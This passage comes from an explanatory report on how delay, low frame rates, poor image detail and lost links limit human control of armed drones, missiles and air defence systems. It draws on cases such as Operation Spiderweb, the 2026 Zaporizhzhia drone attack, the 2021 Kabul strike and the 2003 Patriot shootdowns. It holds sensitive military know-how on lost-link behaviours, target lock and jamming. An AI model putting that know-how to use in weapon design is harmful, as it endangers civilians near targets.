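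Much shorter delays harm aiming. Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware (1993), in *Lag as a determinant of human performance in interactive systems*, asked volunteers to move a cursor onto targets of different sizes while the computer delayed its response. At a delay of 225 milliseconds, the longest they tested, people took 64% longer than with almost no delay, and their error rate more than tripled. The delay slowed people most on small, distant targets, because those require more corrections. Aiming a gun at a vehicle from a moving robot also requires repeated correction, but it is much harder than placing a cursor, so the percentages don't apply to it.

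Driving seems to suffer at a similar delay. Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator in 2019 and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make them drive worse. Varying the delay did not consistently do further harm. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), however, cites earlier work that found people tolerate a small, stable delay better than a highly variable one. The findings may differ because the delay varied more in some studies than in others, or because the driving was harder. A driver can learn to turn the wheel a little early if the delay is always the same, but not if it jumps between a tenth of a second and a full second.

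The *Feasibility Assessment* compares the delays of mobile phone networks with those of ITS-G5, a radio system for direct communication between vehicles and roadside equipment. The driver also experiences delay while the camera captures the picture, one computer compresses it, another unpacks it, and the vehicle's motors turn the wheels. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) offers a way to measure the delay between the operator's movement and the vehicle's. A faster 5G connection will not help much if a slow steering motor causes most of that delay.

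Satellite links add more delay, so for years the US Air Force had a second crew near the runway handle its large drones' take-offs and landings over direct radio. The distant crew controlled the aircraft for the mission in between. Newer software lets the aircraft take off and land by itself, without the distant crew having to make fast corrections by hand.

### What a delay of 1.5 seconds means

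A vehicle at 15 metres per second moves 22.5 metres during a delay of 1.5 seconds. Suppose the video takes 0.9 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.6 seconds to return and take effect. When an obstacle appears on the screen, the vehicle is already 13.5 metres further along the road than the picture shows. It travels another 9 metres between the operator sending a command and the command taking effect.

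That calculation assumes an operator who reacts instantly. If the person needs a second to notice the obstacle and press the brake, the vehicle covers 15 more metres. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs a further 22.5 metres to stop. The full stopping distance is

22.5 m (link) + 15 m (person) + 22.5 m (brakes) = 60 m

At 5 metres per second, the same sum is 7.5 + 5 + 2.5, or 15 metres. Driving slowly is therefore a simple way to compensate for a slow link, although a slow robot is easier to hit.

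The same delay affects aiming at a moving target, even if the robot stands still. In 1.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres, and a truck moving at 10 metres per second covers 15 metres. A gunner who fires at the place shown on the screen would miss both. Aiming ahead helps only if the target keeps its speed and direction.

### Low frame rates and missing data

A weak link may deliver fewer frames per second. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second advances 1 metre between frames at 15 frames per second, and 7.5 metres at 2 frames per second. In 2007, Jessie Chen and Jennifer Thropp reviewed more than 50 studies of low frame rates and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames per second for many tasks, though performance was often still acceptable at around 10.

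The harm from missing data depends on what is missing. Tom Beigbeder and colleagues (2004) had people play *Unreal Tournament 2003*, a shooting game, over a deliberately degraded network. Players rarely noticed when up to 5% of the data packets went missing, but delays of around 100 milliseconds made precise shooting harder. Games can tolerate some missing data because the player's own computer draws the scene and can fill in small gaps. Drone video lacks this protection. Compression software usually sends one full picture followed by a series of changes to it, so one lost packet can smear part of the image until the next full picture arrives.

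### What predictive displays and onboard stabilisation can correct

A predictive display shows the operator where the machine probably is now. A computer calculates how the machine has moved, using the age of the picture and the commands the operator has sent since it was taken, and draws the estimated position over the video. Around 1990, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this with a "phantom robot", a drawn robot arm that moved immediately while the real arm followed. The operator could make several movements without waiting for each one to appear on the video.

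In the driving example, such a display could mark a spot 22.5 metres ahead, where the vehicle will be when the next command takes effect. This makes it much easier to stay on the road. The estimate gets worse if the wheels slip in mud or the drone meets a gust of wind, because the computer's model doesn't include mud or gusts. The display also cannot show a child who stepped on to the road after the camera took the latest picture.

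Onboard stabilisation makes the fast corrections so that the operator doesn't have to. Gyroscopes hold a camera or gun steady while the vehicle bounces, and an autopilot keeps a drone level. Target lock can keep the aim on a moving vehicle. The operator then sends occasional instructions, such as "follow this truck", which work quite well even with a second of delay.

Aids such as stabilisation and target lock can make a machine accurate over a link too poor for manual aiming, but they don't give the operator newer information about the scene. A gun with these aids may hit a truck precisely even though its passengers have changed, or someone has walked up to it, since the last picture arrived. Better aim over a poor link can therefore increase the danger to bystanders, because it lets an army fire where it would previously have had to hold back.

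### Steering, approving and stopping

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) lists monitoring, overriding and deactivating a weapon among the things an operator does through its interface. These functions differ in how good a link they need. The delays and amounts of data below are rough guides because they vary with speed, terrain and equipment.

| Task | What the link must carry | Delay a person can tolerate | When the link must work |
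|---|---|---|---|
| Steering continuously | Live video, often a few megabits per second, and a steady stream of small commands | A few tenths of a second at road speed, more if the machine can stop and wait | All the time |
| Approving a target from an image | One or more sharp images, then a short answer | Seconds or even minutes, if the scene does not change | From the sending of the image until the answer arrives |
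| Sending a stop command | A very short message, plus enough information for the person to see a reason to stop | Less than the time left to prevent the harm | Whenever something goes wrong, often in the last seconds |

When a person approves an attack from an image, the age of the approval matters as much as the quality of the image. A link of 1 megabit per second needs 16 seconds to carry a sharp still image of 2 megabytes. That would be too slow for steering, but it may be enough for approving an attack on a tank parked in an empty field. At a busy crossroads, the same wait could be fatal, because someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time.

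A stop command of 100 bytes takes only 0.8 seconds even over a link of 1 kilobit per second, a thousand times slower. Timing is the difficulty. Imagine a missile that needs 3 seconds to turn far enough away from its target, an operator who needs 2 seconds to recognise a problem and react, and total link delays of 1.5 seconds. The last moment at which a new danger can still lead to a successful abort is

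3 s + 2 s + 1.5 s = 6.5 s before impact

With no link delay, that moment would come 5 seconds before impact. Even then, the person watching could do nothing to save anyone who arrived later.

The operator also needs a reason to send the stop command. If the weapon has a reliable channel for short messages but no video, the operator can cancel the attack after learning something from another source, such as a radio call from troops near the target, but would not see a school bus turn into the street.

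Approving and stopping an attack also differ in what happens when no message arrives. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes an American scale for uncrewed combat aircraft that separates management by consent from management by exception. Under consent, the machine recommends actions and prompts the operator for decisions at key points. Under exception, the machine operates under supervision, and the operator has a set time to cancel or redirect some actions. If the link fails before the operator can respond, an attack that needs consent doesn't begin, but one that the operator can only veto goes ahead unless the weapon is built to cease fire. Requiring approval therefore protects an army with unreliable links better than allowing a veto, though the army will lose some targets.

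### Good enough to steer, too poor to identify

Steering relies on large shapes such as road edges, walls and trees, but telling a fighter from a civilian may depend on whether a long object that covers only a few pixels is a rifle or a spade.

John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured this difference in 1958. He showed observers scale models of military targets through image intensifiers and compared how well they could make out the models with how well they could make out striped test patterns. His unit was the line pair, one dark and one light stripe, which takes at least 2 pixels on a digital screen. For a standing soldier, observers needed about 1.5 line pairs across the body to notice that something was there, 3.8 to recognise it as a person and 8 to identify what kind of person. At those values they succeeded only half the time.

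From 500 metres away, a drone camera with a 40-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers a width of about 364 metres. A 6-metre road is then 21 pixels wide, which is plenty for following it. A person half a metre wide is fewer than 2 pixels wide, too few even for detection by Johnson's measure.

Johnson's 8 line pairs require 16 pixels across the person, which the operator can get by zooming in until the picture covers a width of 40 metres. A rifle 5 centimetres thick would still be less than 2 pixels across. The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, an international standard for security cameras, recommends far more detail for establishing who someone is, at 250 pixels per metre. The picture would then cover a width of about 5 metres.

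Zooming in also hides the surroundings. An operator who can see what a man is carrying may no longer see the family 30 metres away. Zooming in and back out takes time and new pictures, so a slow link makes the operator worse at judging both what the man is carrying and who is near him. If the link can carry only images 320 pixels wide, the widest view that still gives Johnson's 16 pixels per person shrinks from 40 metres to 10.

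More pixels do not help if compression has removed the detail. To fit video through a narrow link, software can send fewer frames, shrink the picture or smooth out fine texture. Smoothing may leave a road looking clear but blur a weapon into a coat. ICAO's order of priority for civil links puts flight-control messages ahead of routine data. On an armed drone built on the same principle, video quality would drop before the commands were affected.

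Experience with surveillance does not make up for a bad image, at least when recognising an individual. In *Face recognition in poor-quality video*, Mike Burton and colleagues (1999) showed security-camera footage of university lecturers to students who knew them, students who did not, and police officers. The students who knew the lecturers recognised them very well. The other students did poorly, and the police officers did no better. A drone crew looking for a named person they have never met is in the same position as the police officers.

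Johnson's observers classified military objects and Burton's recognised faces, so neither experiment measured how often people mistake a civilian for a fighter. Telling civilians from fighters is usually harder than either task. A sharp image may show that a man has a rifle, but in many places farmers, guards and police officers carry rifles too. The operator may need to watch what the man does for several minutes, and the link would have to deliver detailed pictures throughout.

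## What do armed drones and robots do when the link is lost?

When a drone or robot loses contact, it follows instructions that people gave it before the mission, known as its lost-link behaviour. The most cautious instructions tell the machine to stop and wait, and the most permissive let it look for something to attack. One machine may have different instructions for different stages of a mission, so a drone might fly home if it loses contact on the way out but complete its attack if it loses contact in the final dive.

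| Behaviour | What a person has already decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or hover | That the machine should do nothing | Whether contact returns before the battery runs out or the enemy finds the machine |
| Return or land | Where the machine goes, and by what route | Whether it can still navigate, and what is in its way |
| Abort and disarm | That no attack may happen without contact | Where the weapon or its fragments come down |
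| Fly on to a fixed point | The exact place | Who is there when the weapon arrives |
| Continue to a chosen target | The particular object | Whether the software is still following that object, and who is now beside it |
| Search for a type of target | The area, the time limit and the type | Which object the weapon attacks, and whether it really is of that type |

Software selects the target only in the last row. Under American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may not select a new target itself.

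### When the behaviour starts

An autopilot usually counts the seconds since the operator's last valid message and starts its lost-link behaviour when the count reaches a limit. If the limit is 5 seconds, a drone diving at 100 km/h flies another 139 metres before it responds. If jamming cuts the link 3 seconds before impact, the drone will probably hit before the count ends, even if its makers programmed it to abort. A limit of half a second would help, but the drone would also abandon attacks over dropouts that an operator would hardly notice.

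The count covers only one direction of the link. A drone can detect that commands have stopped arriving, but not whether anyone receives its video. If the operator loses the video while commands still get through, the drone carries on as normal until the operator or the control station sends a command to break off.

### Stopping, returning and landing

A ground robot that stops is easy to predict, but it may block a road or fall into enemy hands with its gun and ammunition. If jamming cut the link, stopping also keeps the robot in the jammed area. A hovering drone has the same problem, and its battery may last only minutes. Winged drones circle instead of hovering.

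Flying home often restores contact, because the drone leaves the jammer behind and gets closer to its operator. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its link. Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, calls this only low-level autonomy in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). It is among the most benign lost-link behaviours, because the aircraft carries no weapons, people choose the airfields in advance, and landing does not require judging what someone on the ground is doing.

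Even simple lost-link behaviours can fail. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost contact during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but because of a software fault it flew into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier, operators had lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down because it was heading for the border.

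Returning home is harder for a small attack drone near the front. Jamming may have disrupted its satellite navigation as well as its link. If it does return, the enemy can follow it to its crew, and it brings back a live explosive charge, so an army may well prefer to lose the drone.

### Aborting the attack

A drone can break off an attack by turning away, disarming its warhead or destroying itself. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes Blaze, a drone that attacks other drones. According to UNIAN, Blaze finds and follows its target by radar and camera, but a person has to confirm the attack, and the drone destroys itself if its link breaks. The company's chief executive, Agris Kipurs, values autonomy because it lets countries with few soldiers, such as Latvia, operate many drones, not because it lets a drone strike out of contact.

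Aborting also has dangers. A drone that explodes in the air drops fragments on the fields or roofs below, and a disarmed drone leaves explosives on the ground for others to find.

### Flying on to a fixed point

A weapon that attacks fixed coordinates does not need a link to find them. Cummings gives the example of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground below with stored images and can hit within metres of its target from more than 1,000 miles away. Teams of planners, senior officials and lawyers usually choose and approve such targets days or weeks ahead.

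A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 km/h, so it takes nearly two hours to travel 1,600 km. A bridge will still be in the same place when the missile arrives, but different people will be crossing it. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks over a satellite link. If that link fails, the missile can still reach the bridge, but nobody can redirect it if the traffic changes.

Such a weapon will also hit the wrong target if its planners make a mistake. In May 1999 an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates. Video from the bombs would have helped only if someone watching had recognised the building in time.

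Cheap drones now navigate in a similar way. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company corrects the final approach by visual comparison with a map. She said this helps the aircraft stay on course when communication is lost for a long time, but that a human should still make the final decision.

### How target lock works

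With target lock, the operator finds an object in the drone's video and marks it. Software on the drone then looks for the object in each new camera image and steers towards it. The camera and computer are both on board, so the drone keeps following the object if jamming cuts off the operator's video or commands.

The operator decides which object to attack, and the software works out where that object is now. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that a computer compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces accordingly. He stressed that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator does.

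Manufacturers divide the work between operator and software differently. With the TFL-1, a module that The Fourth Law sells for several types of drone, the operator picks the target and the software then tracks it. On F-Drones' LITAVR, the operator controls only the speed in the last phase of the flight, according to Ukraine's defence ministry. Large missiles can have a similar function. Davidovic (2022) writes in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can continue to its target if it loses its connection in the last moments before the attack.

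The farther a drone flies by itself, the older the operator's last picture can be. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gives that distance as 100 to 1,000 metres for the Ukrainian systems of early 2025. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds and 1,000 metres in 36 seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about 5 metres in 3.6 seconds and 54 metres in 36 seconds. In 54 metres, they could come out of a house and reach a vehicle parked down the street.

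### How a lock goes wrong

Suppose an operator marks an army truck in a line of traffic. A civilian truck of the same size overtakes it, and the two briefly overlap in the camera image. When they separate, the software may follow the civilian truck instead. With a working link, the operator would see the marker jump and could correct it.

Smoke, dust or a row of trees can hide the target completely. The software may estimate where the target will reappear, lock onto the next similar shape, or lose the lock. If it loses the lock, the drone needs a further instruction, such as to turn away or to dive at the place where it last detected the target. People also have to choose that instruction before the flight.

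Decoys cause a different kind of error. If the operator marks an inflatable tank, the drone will waste its warhead even if the software tracks the target perfectly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, states that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It adds that developers have to keep retraining the software on new combat data because the enemy keeps changing its methods.

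A drone that stays perfectly locked on the marked truck can still kill a bystander who reaches the truck after the operator receives the last picture. A drone could in principle carry software that recognises civilians and aborts the strike. Cummings wrote in 2019 that vision systems of this kind were deeply flawed, especially when objects appeared in unusual positions, such as a bus lying on its side. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but no army has published figures on how often its drones mistake civilians for something else.

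### Hit rates

The most widely repeated hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In CSIS's March 2025 report, she puts the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, the software cuts the number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to between one and two, which explains much of the demand for it.

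Bondar's figures are rough. She calls the improvement three- to fourfold, but her ranges imply 3.5- to eightfold. She attributes the low rate partly to pilots' lack of skill, so lost links account for only some of the difference. She also says that precision isn't very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point, so some of the successes may be near misses.

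A think tank, rather than a manufacturer, made the rates public, but it's still unclear who counted the hits. No manufacturer seems to have published a trial that lists flights, misses and types of target. Two other percentages are easy to mistake for such evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates as high as 95% for AI-assisted interceptors, but those drones attack other aircraft. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that a company had automated 95% of an interceptor's engagement cycle, but that figure describes how much of the work the software does, not how often the interceptor hits.

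A hit rate also doesn't measure most of what matters for human control. If a drone switches from an army truck to a farmer's truck and destroys it, the strike might well be counted as a success, especially if nobody had video of the last seconds.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. The pilots controlled the drones from outside Russia through Russian mobile phone networks, according to Bondar's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by CSIS. An open-source autopilot kept the drones stable when commands arrived late or not at all. The SSU claims to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters the number was about 20.

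A few days later, the SSU said that some drones had lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route using AI. It said the warhead went off automatically "upon approaching and making contact with a specific target". UNIAN reported in 2026 that the warheads activated when the drones detected targets. These accounts describe different weapons, because an ordinary impact fuse goes off on contact, while a warhead that responds to a detected target needs software that can recognise one.

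Bondar found no public confirmation that any of the drones had carried out an AI-assisted autonomous strike. Ukrainian planners had reportedly trained software on Soviet bombers in a museum to recognise weak points such as fuel tanks, and she thinks the software probably helped the pilots aim. Janes, a defence publisher, thinks the drones probably flew to their areas by waypoints and operators then guided them to the aircraft by hand.

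People had in any case chosen the targets. According to UNN, Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the SSU, said each operator had been assigned a specific aircraft in advance, along with a model of the terrain and a route to fly. If a drone did finish its attack alone, it was carrying out a person's decision to attack a particular aircraft, or at least a particular parking area.

The operation was also an unusually easy case for continuing without a link. Bombers parked on a military airfield are large, distinctive and slow to move, and few civilians are near them, so even a picture several minutes old would usually have been good enough. A truck on a village road has none of these advantages, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones still could not hit moving trucks. Around the time of Spiderweb, the Institute for the Study of War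 found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

By 2026 target lock had become common, but Ukrainian soldiers still described it as a tool for finishing attacks that people had begun. Dmytro Zhluktenko, the former drone operator cited above, said that some drones can navigate a route by themselves, but that every system then on the battlefield kept a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment said in Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that his unit's drones lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit uses none that select and strike targets without an operator.

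Both men know their own equipment well, but neither can speak for every unit or for secret trials. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said their Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). The software helps the drone pick out a target from a database and guides it to impact. It is unclear from this account whether a person still approves the particular target when no pilot is flying.

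### CODE and cooperation with little contact

The US military's research agency, DARPA, developed software that lets drones work as a group when jamming leaves little bandwidth. It called the programme CODE, for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment. One person supervises the group with broad orders such as "follow this route" or "search and destroy within this area", and the aircraft divide the tasks among themselves.

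Davidovic, who draws on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, identifies three points at which the supervisor controls an attack. The supervisor draws a box around the area to search, confirms each target the aircraft propose, and accepts the plan of attack. The supervisor can draw the box before launch, but the two later decisions need a link. One aircraft in contact could relay the supervisor's confirmation to the rest. If no message gets through, the aircraft must either hold their fire or attack inside the box without those two decisions.

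DARPA tested the software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The testers degraded or cut off communications and confronted the aircraft with unexpected threats. According to DARPA, the group shared information, divided up its tasks and kept to the commander's plan without live human direction. The aircraft were only stand-ins for strike drones, and DARPA's announcement gave no rate of wrong identifications. The tests are good evidence that a group can continue a mission out of contact, but they provide little evidence about whether it would attack the right targets.

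### Drones that search for their own targets

A searching drone is more autonomous than one with target lock because it finds and attacks an object of an assigned type within an assigned area. Israel's Harpy recognises such objects by their radar signals, but newer models use a camera. One expert told UNN that an error during a 200 km flight could make a searching drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

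A drone can recognize an active radar by its signal, and few civilian objects emit a similar one. A drone that searches by camera has to identify vehicles, people and fuel tanks by their appearance, and a soldier's pickup truck may look exactly like a builder's.

The earliest claim that such a drone killed soldiers in Ukraine concerns a test in about 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist article in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone manufacturer Aero Center, described the test. By his account, Ukrainian forces released ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode, with no video and no way to recall them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators then sent ordinary drones to look at the area and reported a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

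UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence for the deaths. Nobody has published footage, and the inspection happened afterwards, in an area where the two armies were fighting. The drones may have killed the soldiers, but other weapons could have too. Channel 24 reports that the experiment was not repeated because Ukrainian rules effectively forbid leaving the final decision to AI.

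There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a building beside it and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that no one was steering it, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. It was one of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, holding unencrypted images of the terrain and code that they said listed the types of object to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, and that the drone failed to get round the building.

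The missing antennas prove only that nobody was flying the drone by radio. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a pre-programmed route to a fixed point would not need them either. The code is much stronger evidence, because it would distinguish a drone searching for a target from one flying to fixed coordinates. But outsiders depend on Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia, to know what the code contains. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

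If the findings are right, people decided to attack the petrol station, and the software then selected the tank. Much of the danger to civilians therefore came from the human decision to attack a place where drivers stop for fuel. Without a link, no operator could see who was there on arrival, steer around the building or call off the attack.

Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In August 2026 she said the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if investigators' findings were confirmed. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones around the city since May. Petrol stations there have begun hanging plastic sheeting around their tanks to mislead the drones' cameras, according to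 Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*.

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that there are no reports of deaths from them. UNITED24 Media writes that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. It is unclear how the Crimean tests fit those rules. Both armies are evidently experimenting with drones that search by camera, but there is no good public evidence that either uses them routinely.

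### Is it safer to abort or to continue?

Aborting an attack when the link is lost is usually safer for people near the target, but it may endanger soldiers who depend on the attack. If a tank is advancing on their trench and the drone turns away, they still have to face the tank. A policy of always aborting also gives the enemy more reason to jam, because jamming would then stop even drones that could have finished the attack by themselves.

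A drone that continues its attack after losing the link acts on old information, and the danger depends on where the attack takes place. Suppose an operator marks a vehicle from 1 km away in each of 100 attacks, and the link fails during the last 36 seconds in 40 of them. The chances in this table are invented for illustration.

| Surroundings | Chance that a civilian comes close after the link fails | Attacks that endanger a newly arrived civilian, out of 40 |
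|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Village road | 1 in 50 | 0.8 |
| Busy street | 1 in 4 | 10 |

Aborting would mean giving up the same 40 attacks in all three places. A single factory setting can't suit both the field and the busy street, because in the field the army would give up those attacks to avoid a tiny risk, while on the street continuing would endanger a civilian in a quarter of the attacks that lost their link.

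An army can reduce the danger without making the drone abort every time it loses its link. If the operator waits until the drone is 200 metres away before marking the target, the operator's last picture is at most about 7 seconds old at impact. But the drone may lose its link before it gets that close. Engineers can also give the operator's approval an expiry time, so that the drone continues if contact fails in the last 5 seconds before impact and turns away if it fails earlier. A commander could then allow a longer time over open country than in a town.

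These measures depend on a person having marked a particular object. If a searching drone loses contact before it finds anything, no person has chosen a target, so software will choose one if the drone continues.

Aborting very late in a dive can be more dangerous than continuing. On a street, a drone that swerves a second before impact may hit the pavement or the house next door instead.

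## Does a working link guarantee human control?

On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. Its link worked, its cameras sent live video, and people had been watching the target for about eight hours.

### The Kabul strike

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They followed one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues a lift and loaded the car with containers of water, which the people watching mistook for explosives. When he drove into his family's courtyard, a Reaper fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

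The military at first claimed to have stopped an imminent attack. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and found no violation of the laws of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

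Said also reported that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, though he thought viewers would have noticed the child only if they were looking for one. Two minutes is far longer than the delay on any satellite link, so latency did not stop the crew from holding their fire. CNN reported that the CIA warned only seconds before the missile hit that civilians, possibly including children, were in the area. The link to the drone was good, but this warning came from another organisation and arrived too late.

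Steven Kwon, who ran the aid organisation, called the review inadequate. He asked how the military could follow an aid worker for eight hours without finding out who he was. When the Pentagon decided in December to punish nobody, he asked how it could kill ten people by mistake and hold no one accountable. Said's explanation and Kwon's criticism can both be right. Confirmation bias may explain why analysts mistook water for explosives, but it does not excuse the military for spending eight hours on the case without assigning anyone to argue that the driver might be innocent. Said recommended giving someone that job in future strikes.

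### The Tornado

The problem takes a different form with the Patriot air defence system, whose crews have a minute or less to decide and depend on a computer's judgement. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the software classifies them by how they fly and shows the crew a symbol for each. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

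In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.
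2. The battery sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted type of query because it had not loaded the codes.
3. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The British inquiry found that the software's criteria were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived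 Self-Defense'* (2004).

In the Tornado case, however, the crew had a working link to the launcher but only a limited one to their headquarters. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

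### The F/A-18

The second case is a better test because the people were in contact. On 2 April, Navy pilot Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. Central Command found that each report made the others more confident. Their communication links spread the error because each crew took the others' reports as independent confirmation.

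Accounts differ on what happened next. The Post's summary of the military investigation states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado so that someone could take a second look before firing. When a missile track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley adds that the track was false, caused by radar interference. The missile found nothing at the track's supposed location, and its seeker then picked up White's jet.

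NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. If Hawley is right, the order reached the launchers from the command centre without error, but it had an effect that the person who gave it did not intend.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually disciplined nobody.

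### Why the crews trusted a system that was usually right

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war and probably destroyed them all, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew that sees only one or two alarms in the whole war can't learn that error rate from experience.

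The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It asked for more operator control. It also criticised the friend-or-foe equipment and the poor exchange of data between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

The U.S. Army worked on those connections. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for voice and data among the improvements, along with software that classified aircraft better. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as planned. He blames short training and the Army's habit of reassigning people before they become expert. Hawley gives no count of these incidents, and he was not a neutral observer, having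 warned against Patriot's automatic mode since 1992. But he had the access to know, and his early warnings proved accurate.

### Bode and Watts on air defence

The political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that the problem extends well beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used. They used manufacturers' brochures, government documents, news reports and existing databases to record how each system had changed over time, how quickly it could respond and how many targets it could handle at once. They also examined failures involving four systems, including an American cruiser's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

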